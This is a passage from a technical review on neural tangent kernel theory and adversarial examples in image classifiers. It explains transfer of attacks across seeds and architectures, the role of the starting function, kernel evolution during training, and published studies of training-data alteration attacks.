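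The kernel and the labels determine these features, so a network in the kernel regime has them even though it does no feature learning. Researchers usually use "features" to mean something different, the outputs of a network's internal units.

Features with large eigenvalues appear first, for the reason given in the last section. When one feature is 63% learned, another with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller is only 1% learned.

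The network learns features with larger eigenvalues faster. For example, if two training points have length 1 and lie 30 degrees apart, the kernel of the two-layer network gives a Gram matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.361 elsewhere. The eigenvector that gives both points the same value has an eigenvalue of 0.861, and the one that gives them opposite values has an eigenvalue of 0.139. Fitting the labels requires only the feature given by the first eigenvector if the labels match, and only the second if they differ. The network learns the second feature about six times more slowly because the output has to change from +1 to −1 between two similar inputs.

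A function that changes this quickly is easier to attack. In a linearised network, the weights must move a distance of $|v_i \cdot Y|/\sqrt{\mu_i}$ to produce feature $i$. The feature's change between two images is at most this distance times the length of the difference between the images' weight gradients. For the two points above, the weights must move 2.5 times as far when the labels differ as when they agree. More generally, a large eigenvalue limits how steep a feature can be, but a feature with a small eigenvalue can be steep without necessarily being so.

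### Robust and non-robust features

Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether real images follow this pattern. They used each feature alone as a classifier and defined its usefulness as its accuracy on held-out images. They defined its robustness as its accuracy after an FGSM attack aimed at that feature alone. A non-robust feature is a useful feature that loses nearly all its accuracy under attack. It helps predict the label, but a tiny perturbation can reverse it.

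Tsilivis and Kempe computed the features of several fully connected and convolutional kernels from MNIST and from the car and aeroplane images. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many others were useful but not robust, and their gradients look like noise to people. A single feature is a weak classifier. In their plots of the top 100 features for each kernel, usefulness peaks at about 80% on the two-class task and 30% on the digits.

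This would explain why the direction of an attack changes during training. For one example photograph, the gradients of both the kernel and the networks form a coherent picture early on and look like noise by step 100,000. Training fits the robust features first and adds non-robust ones later, which is also consistent with accuracy under attack eventually falling to 0%.

Discarding the non-robust features did not reliably make classifiers robust. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by robustness and built new classifiers from only the most robust few. For cars and aeroplanes, this gave some robustness, and there was an optimal number of features to keep. On the digits, they could not get useful accuracy without giving up robustness.

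The eigenvalues may also affect how much of the gradient two seeds share. A small error in the kernel can mix eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close together, as those near the bottom usually are, but it barely changes an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is far from the others. Two finite networks should therefore agree better on the top features than on the lower ones. If so, the non-robust features that make attacks easy would contribute much of the seed-specific part of the gradient. Cosines computed separately for the top and bottom features could test this, but cosines of the full gradients cannot.

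### Might the same explanation work across architectures?

Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that kernel theory might also explain transfer between networks of different depths. Each additional layer changes the kernel of a fully connected network by a fairly simple formula, given in the last section, so kernels of different depths might lead to similar attacks.

The kernels' features offer some support for a kernel explanation of transfer. For one photograph of a car, the gradients of the top five features look much alike across seven kernels. The fourth feature appears to represent the image's main colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. Plots of the features' usefulness against their robustness also change little between architectures on the same dataset.

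Fully connected kernels should behave this way because, for images of equal length, each kernel depends only on the angle between two images, whatever its depth. If the images were spread evenly over a sphere, all of these kernels would, by symmetry, have the same eigenvectors in the limit of many images, and only their eigenvalues would differ. Real images are not spread evenly, so the eigenvectors match only approximately.

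There is less evidence for attacks than for features. The comparison of gradients across kernels is visual and covers only the top features, which tend to be robust, whereas an attack late in training uses many lower-ranked ones. Tsilivis and Kempe transferred attacks to a trained network only from the kernel of that network's own architecture. They also visualised features only for fairly simple architectures, because kernel derivatives take a lot of computation.

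### Kernel attacks on the training data

The kernel can also predict how a network will respond to changes in its training images. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, used it to alter training images so that networks trained on them would do badly on ordinary test images. The labels stay the same and the changes are small, at most 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Someone who publishes photographs might alter them this way to make them useless for training.

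Designing such changes normally takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out how each change affects the whole course of training. The kernel formula gives the trained function directly, so Yuan and Wu could differentiate its loss on held-out images with respect to the training images. They then took ten steps along the sign of the gradient to raise this loss, keeping the changes within the limit at each step, much as PGD does for a single image.

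The changes also harmed networks far from the kernel regime. The test accuracy of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to below 40%, even though the kernel was that of a fully connected architecture. The ResNet18 trained with cross-entropy loss, small batches, random crops and flips, and a learning rate that started at 0.1. The standard deviation of its accuracy over five runs was less than two percentage points, so the damage did not depend on particular starting weights.

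The result depends strongly on the training time used in the formula. When Yuan and Wu used the kernel's prediction after infinitely long training, the same ResNet18 still reached 90%. They explain that the resulting changes would take effect only very late, after practical training has stopped. Shorter times produced simpler, smoother changes, which fits the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first. A short training time leaves mainly the features with large eigenvalues. The attack may therefore have carried over to the ResNet18 through patterns that most networks learn early, which would not require the ResNet18's input gradient to match the kernel's.

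Yuan and Wu give two reasons for the transfer. First, the kernel's prediction is an average over infinitely many networks with different starting weights, so it does not reflect the quirks of any one network. Second, they found that the loss changes more smoothly with the training images in wider networks, which should help the search find alterations that work on other networks. Neither reason requires the trained network to stay close to the kernel.

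Yuan and Wu also tested transfer across depths, but only from one kernel to another. Changes they designed on a five-layer kernel worked well against kernels with other depths, up to about 100 layers, and other spreads of starting weights. They used 512 training images to save computation. This supports the idea that kernels of different depths respond similarly, but it doesn't show that trained networks of those depths do.

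Later tests suggest kernel theory is less essential to the effect. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 images altered by eight methods. The kernel method lowered test accuracy to 55%, but five others lowered it further, one of them to 31%. Adversarial training largely removed the protection: a VGG19 reached 83% on the altered images, compared with about 85% on clean ones. They also review studies in which simple transformations, such as converting the images to greyscale, undid much of the effect.

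Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest that using the kernel may help both this method and Tsilivis and Kempe's attack fool many kinds of network. But Tsilivis and Kempe tried their attack only on two-layer networks, so the evidence doesn't show that it fools many kinds.

The altered training images may transfer for a simpler reason. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted logistic regression, which can use only a weighted sum of pixel values, to the CIFAR-10 training images. It correctly classified 48% of the clean images but 99.8% of the images altered by the kernel method. The alterations evidently add a simple pattern for each class. A network can learn that pattern instead of the objects in the photographs, whether or not its training resembles kernel regression.

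## Does the explanation survive when the random starting function is kept?

Kernel theory predicts the same input gradient for every seed only if each network's output starts at zero, which isn't true of ordinary networks. When a network keeps its starting function, its trained gradient has a part shared by all seeds and a part specific to its own seed. The size of the starting weights largely determines which part is larger. With the same kernel and training data, two seeds' gradients can be nearly parallel if the starting weights are small and almost perpendicular if they are large.

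### The shared part and the seed-specific part

Let $A_t(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\lambda \Theta(X,X) t}\right)$. This row of numbers turns values at the training inputs into a prediction at $x$. The solution of the training equation then separates into two terms:

$$f_t(x) = A_t(x)\,Y + \big[f_0(x) - A_t(x)\,f_0(X)\big].$$

The first term is the kernel regression solution, which is the same for every seed if the network is infinitely wide. The bracket is the starting function minus kernel regression's prediction of $f_0(x)$ from the values of $f_0$ at the training inputs. After long training the bracket is zero at every training input, but it usually isn't zero between them.

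The input gradient splits into the same two parts. Let $M$ be the length of the shared part, which is the gradient of the first term, and let $S$ be the typical length of the seed-specific part, which is the gradient of the bracket.

Lee and colleagues derived how the trained outputs vary over seeds. In a very wide network, the values of $f_0$ at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. Let $K(x,x')$ be the covariance of $f_0(x)$ and $f_0(x')$. The bracket is linear in $f_0$, so the trained outputs are also normally distributed, with mean $A_t(x)\,Y$ and covariance

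$$\Sigma_t(x,x') = K(x,x') - A_t(x)K(X,x') - K(x,X)A_t(x')^\top + A_t(x)K(X,X)A_t(x')^\top.$$

The labels affect only the mean. Doubling every label would double $M$ and leave $S$ unchanged. Differentiating $\Sigma_t$ once with respect to $x$ and once with respect to $x'$, then setting $x' = x$, gives the covariance matrix of the seed-specific part. The sum of the matrix's diagonal entries is that part's average squared length, $S^2$.

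The seed-specific parts of two networks are independent and have mean zero. In thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, unless they strongly favour a few directions. The inner product of the two gradients is then about $M^2$ and each has a squared length of about $M^2 + S^2$, so

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{M^2}{M^2+S^2}.$$

| Length of the seed-specific part | Cosine between two seeds | Cosine between one seed and the kernel's gradient |
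|---|---|---|
| $S = M/3$ | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| $S = M$ | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| $S = 3M$ | 0.1 | 0.32 |

The formula also predicts that the cosine rises during training. At the start, $M$ is zero and the gradients of two seeds are unrelated. As training proceeds, $M$ grows and $S$ usually shrinks, so the gradients become more similar.

In the earlier example with two training points, suppose the starting weights come from a standard normal distribution. Before training, the output at the test point (0.866, 0.5) has a standard deviation of 0.71 over seeds. After long training, the standard deviation is 0.23 and the mean is 0.388, so about 5% of seeds would give the point the wrong label. The shared part of the gradient has length 1.48, and training reduces the seed-specific part from 1 to 0.43, so the gradients from two seeds have a cosine of about 0.92.

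### How much of the starting function does training remove?

Zhang and colleagues tested the split for fully trained networks in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*. They trained networks with 100,000 hidden units on the prices of 400 houses. They then accurately predicted an ordinary network's outputs for 106 other houses by combining its starting function with the outputs of networks that start from zero. Networks that start from zero gave noticeably different outputs from ordinary ones and had a lower test error.

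In a one-dimensional test, the part of $f_0$ that remained after training was mostly rapid fluctuations, which a few training points cannot determine. Rapid fluctuations have steep slopes relative to their height, so they affect the input gradients more than the outputs.

More training data removes more of $f_0$, but very slowly when the inputs have many dimensions. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved that starting from $f_0$ gives the same error as starting from zero and fitting the target minus $f_0$. Even when the target is smooth, that difference is hard to fit because $f_0$ is rough. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, they showed that the average squared error cannot fall faster than about $N^{-3/(d+3)}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the input dimension. At that rate, halving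 the error takes about 6 times as much data in 5 dimensions and 20 times as much in 10. In 3,072 dimensions the exponent is below 0.001, so extra data hardly reduces the error.

Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that kernel theory does not fully explain real networks. They estimated that the labels of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images) are much smoother functions of the image than $f_0$ is. If the theory held, the starting function would therefore be the main obstacle to accuracy. But real networks also start from a random function, and they classify these images well.

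### One gradient step fools every lazily trained network

The starting function can matter even more for robustness, because a random network already has adversarial examples. For example, if $x$ has length 1 and the $d$ entries of $w$ are standard normal, the random linear function $w \cdot x$ typically has an output of about 1 in size. Its gradient, $w$, has length about $\sqrt{d}$. A step of length $1/\sqrt{d}$ against the gradient therefore lowers the output by about 1, which is often enough to change its sign. For a 3,072-value image, that step is about 2% of the image's length.

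Several papers prove this for random networks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one gradient step of this relative size changes the sign of the output. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to random ReLU networks with more layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) proved for a wider range of two-layer networks that the relative size of the perturbation goes to zero as the input dimension and width grow.

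Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) extended the argument to trained networks in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*. They studied the two-layer ReLU network from the kernel derivation, with $n$ hidden units and standard normal starting weights. In their lazy regime, every weight vector ends within $C_0/\sqrt{n}$ of its starting point, for some constant $C_0$. They proved that for any given input of length 1, with high probability over the starting weights, one gradient step with length of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ changes the predicted label of every network in this regime. The result holds for any training algorithm and any training data.

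The proof bounds three quantities:

- The output is at most a constant. It starts that way, and small weight changes can add only another constant.
- The input gradient has a length of at least $\sqrt{d}/4$. The starting gradient is of order $\sqrt{d}$, and training changes it by only order 1.
- Over a distance of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, the gradient changes by much less than $\sqrt{d}$, so the network is nearly linear along the step.

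The theorem applies only to widths between about $d^{2.4}$ and $e^{d^{0.24}}$, up to constant factors. If those factors were 1, such a width would exist only when $d$, the number of input values, exceeded about 3 million. Experiments are therefore the better guide for ordinary images.

Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units to tell handwritten zeros from ones in images of 25 to 784 pixels. They stopped training if any weight vector left the lazy regime. Every network had a test error below 1%, yet the smallest single step that changed a label shrank with the number of pixels $d$ roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$, as the theorem predicts.

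Adversarial training didn't help networks that had to stay in the lazy regime. With 1,000 hidden units, their accuracy under PGD fell to zero once the perturbations were slightly longer than $5/\sqrt{d}$. But for full-size images and perturbations of length 0.2, networks became completely robust when their weight vectors were allowed to move slightly more than $25/\sqrt{n}$.

### Would these attacks transfer to another seed?

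If the random starting function is kept, adversarial examples should transfer poorly between networks, because the function's gradient dominates the attack and differs from seed to seed. This is an inference from the proof. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over five random runs but didn't test attacks from one run on the network from another.

Taking many steps would probably not help. In the earlier ripple example, PGD could get past a seed-specific feature because the feature was much narrower than the budget. Here the gradient hardly changes during the attack, so PGD would keep following nearly the same seed-specific direction.

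The proof also suggests that an attack on one network should fool another with the same starting weights, even if the two learn from different data, because they share the starting gradient. An attacker could compute the perturbation from the untrained network. Networks with different seeds should share few adversarial examples, even if they learn from the same data. Ordinary networks don't fit this pattern. In tests by Papernot and colleagues, at least 49% of attacks transferred between networks that had different seeds and different training images.

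The inference is weaker for small images, where a contribution of order 1 may not be small compared with $\sqrt{d}$. For 784 pixels, the starting gradient has length about 20. Ignoring units that switch on or off, training can add a vector of length at most about $C_0/2$, and Wang and colleagues used values of $C_0$ from 10 to 40. If everything that training adds were shared, the cosine between the gradients from two seeds could be as high as 0.06 for $C_0 = 10$ and 0.5 for $C_0 = 40$. They found longer gradients at larger values of $C_0$, so training probably made a visible contribution.

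### The same kernel with different starting weights

Tsilivis and Kempe used the same kind of network and found that its gradient was close to the kernel's for every seed. The two results are compatible because Tsilivis and Kempe used starting weights that were 100 times smaller.

Suppose we add 3,070 coordinates to the example with two training points, so that the inputs have as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. The new coordinates are zero for both training points and for the test point, so the kernel and the shared part of the gradient stay the same. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\sigma$, the starting gradient has a variance of $\sigma^2/2$ along each new coordinate. The correction for the training data has no component along these coordinates, so training doesn't change the starting gradient along them.

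| Standard deviation of starting weights | Shared part, $M$ | Seed-specific part, $S$ | Cosine between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 39.2 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 3.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 1.48 | 0.39 | 0.93 |

Kernel theory therefore predicts very different amounts of transfer between networks with the same architecture, kernel and data, depending on the standard deviation. At a standard deviation of 1, an attack on a network trained from one seed would have almost no effect on a network trained from another, while at 0.01 it would have 93% of a direct attack's effect.

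Real training sets constrain many more directions than two points do, but they may not change this conclusion. Suppose the training images were spread evenly over a sphere and numbered many more than 3,072 but far fewer than 3,072 squared, about 9.4 million. Kernel regression could then learn the linear part of $f_0$ and little else. The linear part accounts for about half of the starting gradient's squared length, so $S$ would fall only from 39 to about 28 in the first row.

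Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply in the same way to small starting weights. Multiplying all the weights by 100 raises a standard deviation of 0.01 to 1 without changing any predicted label, but it also means the weights moved 100 times as far. A network with $C_0 = 10$ becomes one with $C_0 = 1{,}000$, and the change in the gradient from training is no longer small compared with $\sqrt{d}$.

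### Adding the starting function to a tangent model

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, compared linearised networks with and without the starting function. Their networks learned a quadratic function from an unlimited supply of normally distributed inputs. They measured fragility by the average squared length of the input gradient, relative to the same average for the target function.

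According to their theorem, keeping the starting function leaves the average test error unchanged but makes the network more fragile. The increase equals the fragility of the untrained network, just as $S^2$ adds to $M^2$ in the cosine formula. The increase is smaller when the target function is larger. This also fits the formula, because larger labels lengthen only the shared part.

However, the two halves of the theorem are hard to reconcile when the network is at least as wide as the input. The test error without the starting function then goes to zero, so by the theorem the error with it does too. But a quadratic function that matches the target on normally distributed inputs must also match its gradient, so keeping the starting function can't make the network more fragile. The linearised model can also represent the starting function exactly, so training on unlimited data could cancel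 it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much of the starting function survives. This problem doesn't arise with limited data, because training constrains the starting function only at the training inputs.

### Ways to remove the starting function

#### Subtraction

Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted $f_0(x)$ after training, which left the correction $-A_t(x)\,f_0(X)$ in place. With their starting weights, the initial outputs for CIFAR-10 images would be about 0.2 in size if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and are typically about 0.5. The remaining term then acts like an error of 0.2 in labels of size 1. Even if this error were as hard to fit as the labels, $S$ would be about a fifth of $M$ and the cosine between two seeds would be about 0.96.

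Without the subtraction, the starting gradient would add a seed-specific part with a length of up to 0.39. An FGSM attack of 8/255 lowers the output by 1 if the gradient has a length of about 0.7. If $M$ has that value late in training, the cosine between two seeds would be about 0.77, but it would be much lower early in training, when $M$ is small. The subtraction therefore matters most for the high similarity that Tsilivis and Kempe found in the first few hundred steps. It also means that they attacked a different function from the one an ordinary user would deploy, which includes $f_0$.

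Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, instead subtract the starting function before training. The network then starts from an output of zero when it learns the labels, so neither $f_0(x)$ nor the correction appears in the kernel solution.

#### Paired networks

Hou and colleagues pair networks so that their starting functions cancel, which doubles the number of weights. Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such a pair, because the pair's two large starting gradients cancel exactly and the theorem assumes independent starting weights.

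Paired networks can still be fragile for a different reason, which is that they fit the noise in their training labels. Hou and colleagues studied regression with noisy labels, where an attacker can move each input by up to $r$. They measured the average of the largest squared error the attacker can cause. If training stops at the right time, this error shrinks at the best possible rate as the number of training examples $N$ grows, down to a floor of order $r^2$ in two or more dimensions. If training continues until the network fits the noisy labels exactly, the error is at least of order $\log(N r^d)$. This lower bound grows without limit if the number of training examples within the attacker's reach keeps rising.

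In one of their experiments, a network with 100,000 hidden units learned from ten noisy points. Its output was smooth early in training but later formed sharp spikes at the training points. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel and the data determine these spikes, so networks with different seeds would have the same spikes, and attacks that exploit them would transfer. The fragility that Wang and colleagues describe comes from the starting weights, so attacks that exploit it should not transfer between seeds.

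#### Small starting weights

In the two-layer ReLU network with fixed signs, multiplying the starting weights by a small number shrinks $f_0$ and its gradient by the same factor. The starting kernel doesn't change, because the directions of the weight vectors, not their lengths, determine which units are active.

With smaller starting weights, however, the network needs more units to stay in the kernel regime. Training moves each weight vector by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ whatever its length, where $n$ is the number of units. The share of units that can switch on or off is therefore roughly proportional to $1/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. For example, with 10,000 units, inputs of length 1 and weight changes of exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$, at most 0.8% of the units could switch if $\sigma$ is 1, but up to 68% could if it is 0.01. To keep the share constant,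 $n$ must grow as $1/\sigma^2$, so weights 100 times smaller need 10,000 times as many units.

*A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* points out that small weights in deeper networks can also shrink the kernel, which slows training and changes what the network learns. Setting all the weights to zero would stop training altogether.

### Differences between seeds that remain at finite width

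Removing the starting function doesn't make finite networks identical, because each seed also has a slightly different kernel. Kobayashi and colleagues separated the two effects on the output of a linearised network. The variance over seeds is approximately the sum of four terms:

- The starting function contributes the variance that the network would have if every seed used the average kernel. This term doesn't vanish as the width grows.
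- Differences between the seeds' kernels change how each network fits the labels.
- The same differences change how each network corrects its starting function at the training points.
- A further term comes from the correlation between these effects.

The last three terms shrink in proportion to $1/n$. Subtracting the starting function before training leaves only the effect of the kernels on how the network fits the labels.

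Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed the $1/n$ rate for the kernel terms in groups of 100 linearised networks trained on small subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The kernel terms still made up a noticeable part of the variance at fairly large widths. They also proved, under an assumption supported by experiments, that the linearisation error for networks with one hidden layer is at most of order $1/n$, so this error doesn't overwhelm the kernel terms in ordinary training.

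If input gradients behave like outputs, $S$ should shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ when there is no starting function, while $M$ stays the same. Two seeds with a cosine of 0.90 at 1,000 units would then have a cosine of about 0.99 at 10,000. Tsilivis and Kempe used both widths, so comparing their networks could show whether kernel differences explain why the cosines were below 1. But the variance results are for outputs, and input gradients could converge more slowly.

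The starting function can also affect the outputs of trained networks that don't train linearly. Kobayashi and colleagues trained groups of convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and used the disagreement within each group to detect unfamiliar images. The score was the probability that the networks disagree more about an unfamiliar image than a familiar one. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes, the networks scored 0.79 with their starting functions and 0.69 without them. The linearised networks scored almost the same, 0.81 and 0.69. Removing the starting function also changed how well large residual networks detected unfamiliar images after training on all of CIFAR-10, even though their training loss was almost zero. However, training constrains the starting function least on unfamiliar images, so these results don't show how much of it remains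 in the gradients at ordinary test images.

A method from the same paper could answer this. To isolate the effect of the starting function, Kobayashi and colleagues gave every network in a group the same starting weights, subtracted the function those weights compute, and added a different untrained network to each output. The networks in such a group have the same starting kernel and differ only in their starting functions. Measuring transfer between them, and then between networks with different starting weights but a starting function of zero, would show how much randomness in the starting function and in the kernel each reduces transfer.

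## Does the explanation hold for networks that learn features?

The fixed-kernel explanation fails for ordinary networks because their kernels change substantially during training. *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues) found that attacks computed from a ResNet18's starting kernel did not transfer at all to the trained network. Networks trained from different seeds could still have similar input gradients if their kernels changed in similar ways. A theory of very wide networks that learn features predicts that they do, but the few measurements of practical-sized networks suggest that different runs end with different kernels.

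### How to measure a changing kernel

A finite network's empirical kernel, $\Theta_t$, is the network's own kernel at time $t$ in training. Researchers usually compute the kernel's Gram matrix on a few hundred training images, because the full matrix for CIFAR-10 would have 2.5 billion entries for each output.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, compare two Gram matrices $K_1$ and $K_2$ by their kernel distance,

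$$d(K_1,K_2) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_1K_2^\top)}{\lVert K_1\rVert_F\,\lVert K_2\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The fraction is the cosine between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers, and the corresponding angle shows how far the kernel has rotated. The distance is 0 if one matrix is a multiple of the other, and it never exceeds 1 for Gram matrices. It ignores the kernel's overall size, which affects only the speed of training.

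The kernel distance can be small even when the kernel has changed in an important way. Suppose that two images show cats and two show dogs. At the start, each image has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with every other image. After training, the value is still 1 for each image with itself, but it is 0.9 between the two cats, 0.9 between the two dogs, and 0.1 between any cat and any dog. The kernel distance between the start and the end of training is only 0.13, a rotation of 30 degrees. But the eigenvalue of the label pattern (+1 for cats, −1 for dogs) has risen from 0.5 to 1.7, so a network with the new kernel would learn these labels 3.4 times as fast.

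The input gradient depends on $\nabla_x \Theta_t(x,x_i)$, the rate at which the kernel values change as the image $x$ changes. Kernel distance compares only the values at a fixed set of images, so two kernels can be close by this measure and still produce different attacks.

### How much the kernel changes

Fort and colleagues trained two kinds of residual network and a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In each case the kernel changed rapidly during the first few passes over the data, then more slowly. The slowdown also occurred when the learning rate stayed constant, so it was not just an effect of reducing the learning rate.

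To test how useful the changed kernel was, they then trained a network normally for some time, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and continued training with the kernel fixed. The test error with the kernel from the third or fourth pass was at most a third of that with the starting kernel. With a kernel from between passes 30 and 90, the error roughly matched that of a network trained normally for all 200 passes.

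Kernel theory assumes very wide networks and a very small learning rate, so the learning rate might have caused the mismatch. But when Fort and colleagues used a very low learning rate, ordinary training still did better than switching to linearised training within the first few passes through the data. So finite width, or the way the output scales with width, probably matters too.

Tsilivis and Kempe saw similar changes in small convolutional networks, with three layers for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10. They trained these networks without data augmentation and at a fixed learning rate of 0.01. The kernel rotated quickly at first and then more slowly, and its entries kept growing until late in training.

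The kernel can also start changing again. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023), Li, Li and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes and cut the learning rate after passes 100 and 150. The kernel barely changed from about pass 10 to pass 100, then changed sharply after the first cut. Loo and colleagues had concluded that the kernel was close to its final form within 30 passes, but they trained for only 100.

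In Tsilivis and Kempe's CIFAR-10 network, adversarial training made the kernel rotate further than ordinary training did, but settle much earlier and grow far less. The 20 largest eigenvalues also made up a larger share of the sum of squared eigenvalues. If networks trained from different seeds are most similar in the features with the largest eigenvalues, as suggested earlier, adversarially trained networks should have more similar gradients than ordinary ones. This would fit the finding of Mądry and colleagues that attacks from PGD-trained networks remain effective against other PGD-trained networks, but the prediction hasn't been tested using the kernels themselves.

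### What the starting kernel still predicts

The starting kernel partly predicts what a network will learn. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) relabelled the CIFAR-10 images by the sign of an eigenfunction of the starting kernel, using a different eigenfunction for each task. An eigenfunction extends an eigenvector of the Gram matrix to all inputs. Ordinary networks and their linearised versions both became less accurate as the eigenvalue fell, so the eigenvalues correctly ranked the tasks by difficulty. The linearised versions did much better than the ordinary networks on these tasks, even though ordinary networks usually do better on real labels.

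They also studied tasks where the label depends on the position of the image along one direction $u$, that is, on the sign of $u \cdot x$. For normally distributed inputs, they proved that the match between the function $u \cdot x$ and the starting kernel is

$$\alpha(u) = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\nabla^2_{x,w} f_0(x)\right] u \,\right\rVert^2 .$$

The matrix $\nabla^2_{x,w} f_0$ describes how the input gradient changes when each weight changes slightly. So if $\alpha(u)$ is large, small weight changes can give the network a steep slope along $u$. Convolutional networks learned the tasks better when $\alpha(u)$ was larger, as predicted from the kernel.

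This offers a partial explanation for transfer without assuming a fixed kernel. The preferred directions depend on the architecture, so networks with different seeds should have similar ones, and training would tilt all of their input gradients towards those directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured how well networks learn, not whether they share adversarial examples, so the size of this effect is unknown.

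### Attacks from the starting kernel

Loo and colleagues tested whether a kernel from one stage of training predicts the final network's adversarial examples. They trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, stopped at various points, and trained the linearised network for another 100 epochs. In a version they call centred, they subtracted the network's output at the stopping point. The centred classifier starts from an output of zero, so the earlier training affects it only through the kernel.

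They made PGD attacks on these classifiers with a budget of 4/255 and tried them on the fully trained network. Their score is the drop in that network's accuracy under these attacks, divided by the drop under PGD attacks made on the network itself. For example, if its accuracy is 90% on ordinary images, 45% under the transferred attacks and 0% under the direct ones, the score is 0.5. The score measures accuracy lost over all test images, rather than the share of successful attacks that transfer.

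Attacks from the starting kernel had no effect on the trained networks, whether training was ordinary or adversarial. In Tsilivis and Kempe's wide two-layer networks, by contrast, kernel attacks were as effective as direct ones. This failure is also harder to explain than poor transfer between seeds, because the attacks failed even though they used each network's own starting kernel.

In this experiment, the centred classifier built on the starting kernel was only 34% accurate on CIFAR-10. Its gradients may therefore reflect a failure to learn the task as well as the wrong kernel, and a more accurate fixed kernel might do better. The experiment also used the kernel of a finite network, whereas Tsilivis and Kempe used the exact infinite-width kernel.

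### Why the final kernel is not enough

Replacing the starting kernel with the final one does not solve the problem. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the centred classifiers that Loo and colleagues trained on ordinary images using three different kernels.

| Fixed kernel | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting kernel | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| Final kernel after ordinary training | 85.1% | 41.4% |
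| Final kernel after adversarial training | 79.7% | 55.5% |

After ordinary training, a classifier built from the network's final kernel kept 41% accuracy under attack, while the network itself kept essentially none. Predicting the network's robustness from that kernel would therefore badly overestimate it.

The training equation shows why. Integrating it over a training run of length $T$, and then differentiating with respect to the input, gives

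$$\nabla_x f_T(x) = \nabla_x f_0(x) - \lambda \int_0^T \sum_i \big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_x\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,dt .$$

This formula assumes squared loss and very small training steps, but it holds for networks of any width. The input gradient sums contributions from every kernel the network has had during training, each weighted by the errors that remained at that time. If the errors halve every five passes through the training data and the kernel stays roughly the same size, the first 15 passes contribute seven-eighths of the total. If the kernel grows, later passes contribute a larger share.

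In Loo and colleagues' networks, linearised training that began after about 30 passes added very little to the network's output. Attacks computed with the kernel from around pass 15 transferred to the final network much better than attacks computed with the initial kernel, and slightly better than those computed with later kernels. Loo and colleagues conclude that the network's adversarial examples resemble those of some early kernels more than those of the final kernel.

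Two networks trained from different seeds could end with identical kernels and still have different input gradients. For the gradients to match, the kernels would also have to agree early in training, when the kernels change fastest and the errors are largest.

Some of the 41% may reflect the difficulty of attacking these classifiers rather than real robustness. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) found this problem in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, where they altered training images to make kernel regression robust. With 5,000 altered MNIST images, the kernel of a three-layer convolutional network reached 96.3% accuracy on ordinary test images and 76.6% under PGD with a budget of 0.3. Networks trained on altered images also resisted attacks that follow the gradient.

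However, both the kernels and the networks had input gradients close to zero, so PGD, which relies on those gradients, was poor at finding adversarial examples. Stronger attacks, including ones that do not use gradients, succeeded against both. The kernel results of Tsilivis and colleagues did carry over to the networks, since both had the same weakness, but PGD had made both look more robust than they were.

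Loo and colleagues acknowledge that PGD might not reliably test their centred classifiers. But PGD affects these classifiers and the network very differently, which shows that the final kernel alone does not reproduce the network's gradients. This conclusion would hold even if stronger attacks broke the classifiers too.

### Do different seeds learn the same kernel?

The most direct test would be to train several networks from different seeds and compare their kernels throughout training. The studies by Fort et al., Loo et al. and Li et al. come close, but none reports that comparison.

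Fort and colleagues copied a network partway through training and trained the copies on different random batches. The earlier they made the copies, the further apart the final kernels were. Most of the drop in distance between kernels came from sharing the first few passes through the training data. Random batches can therefore push two networks towards different kernels even if they start from the same weights. Networks trained with different seeds also start from different weights, so their final kernels probably differ at least as much.

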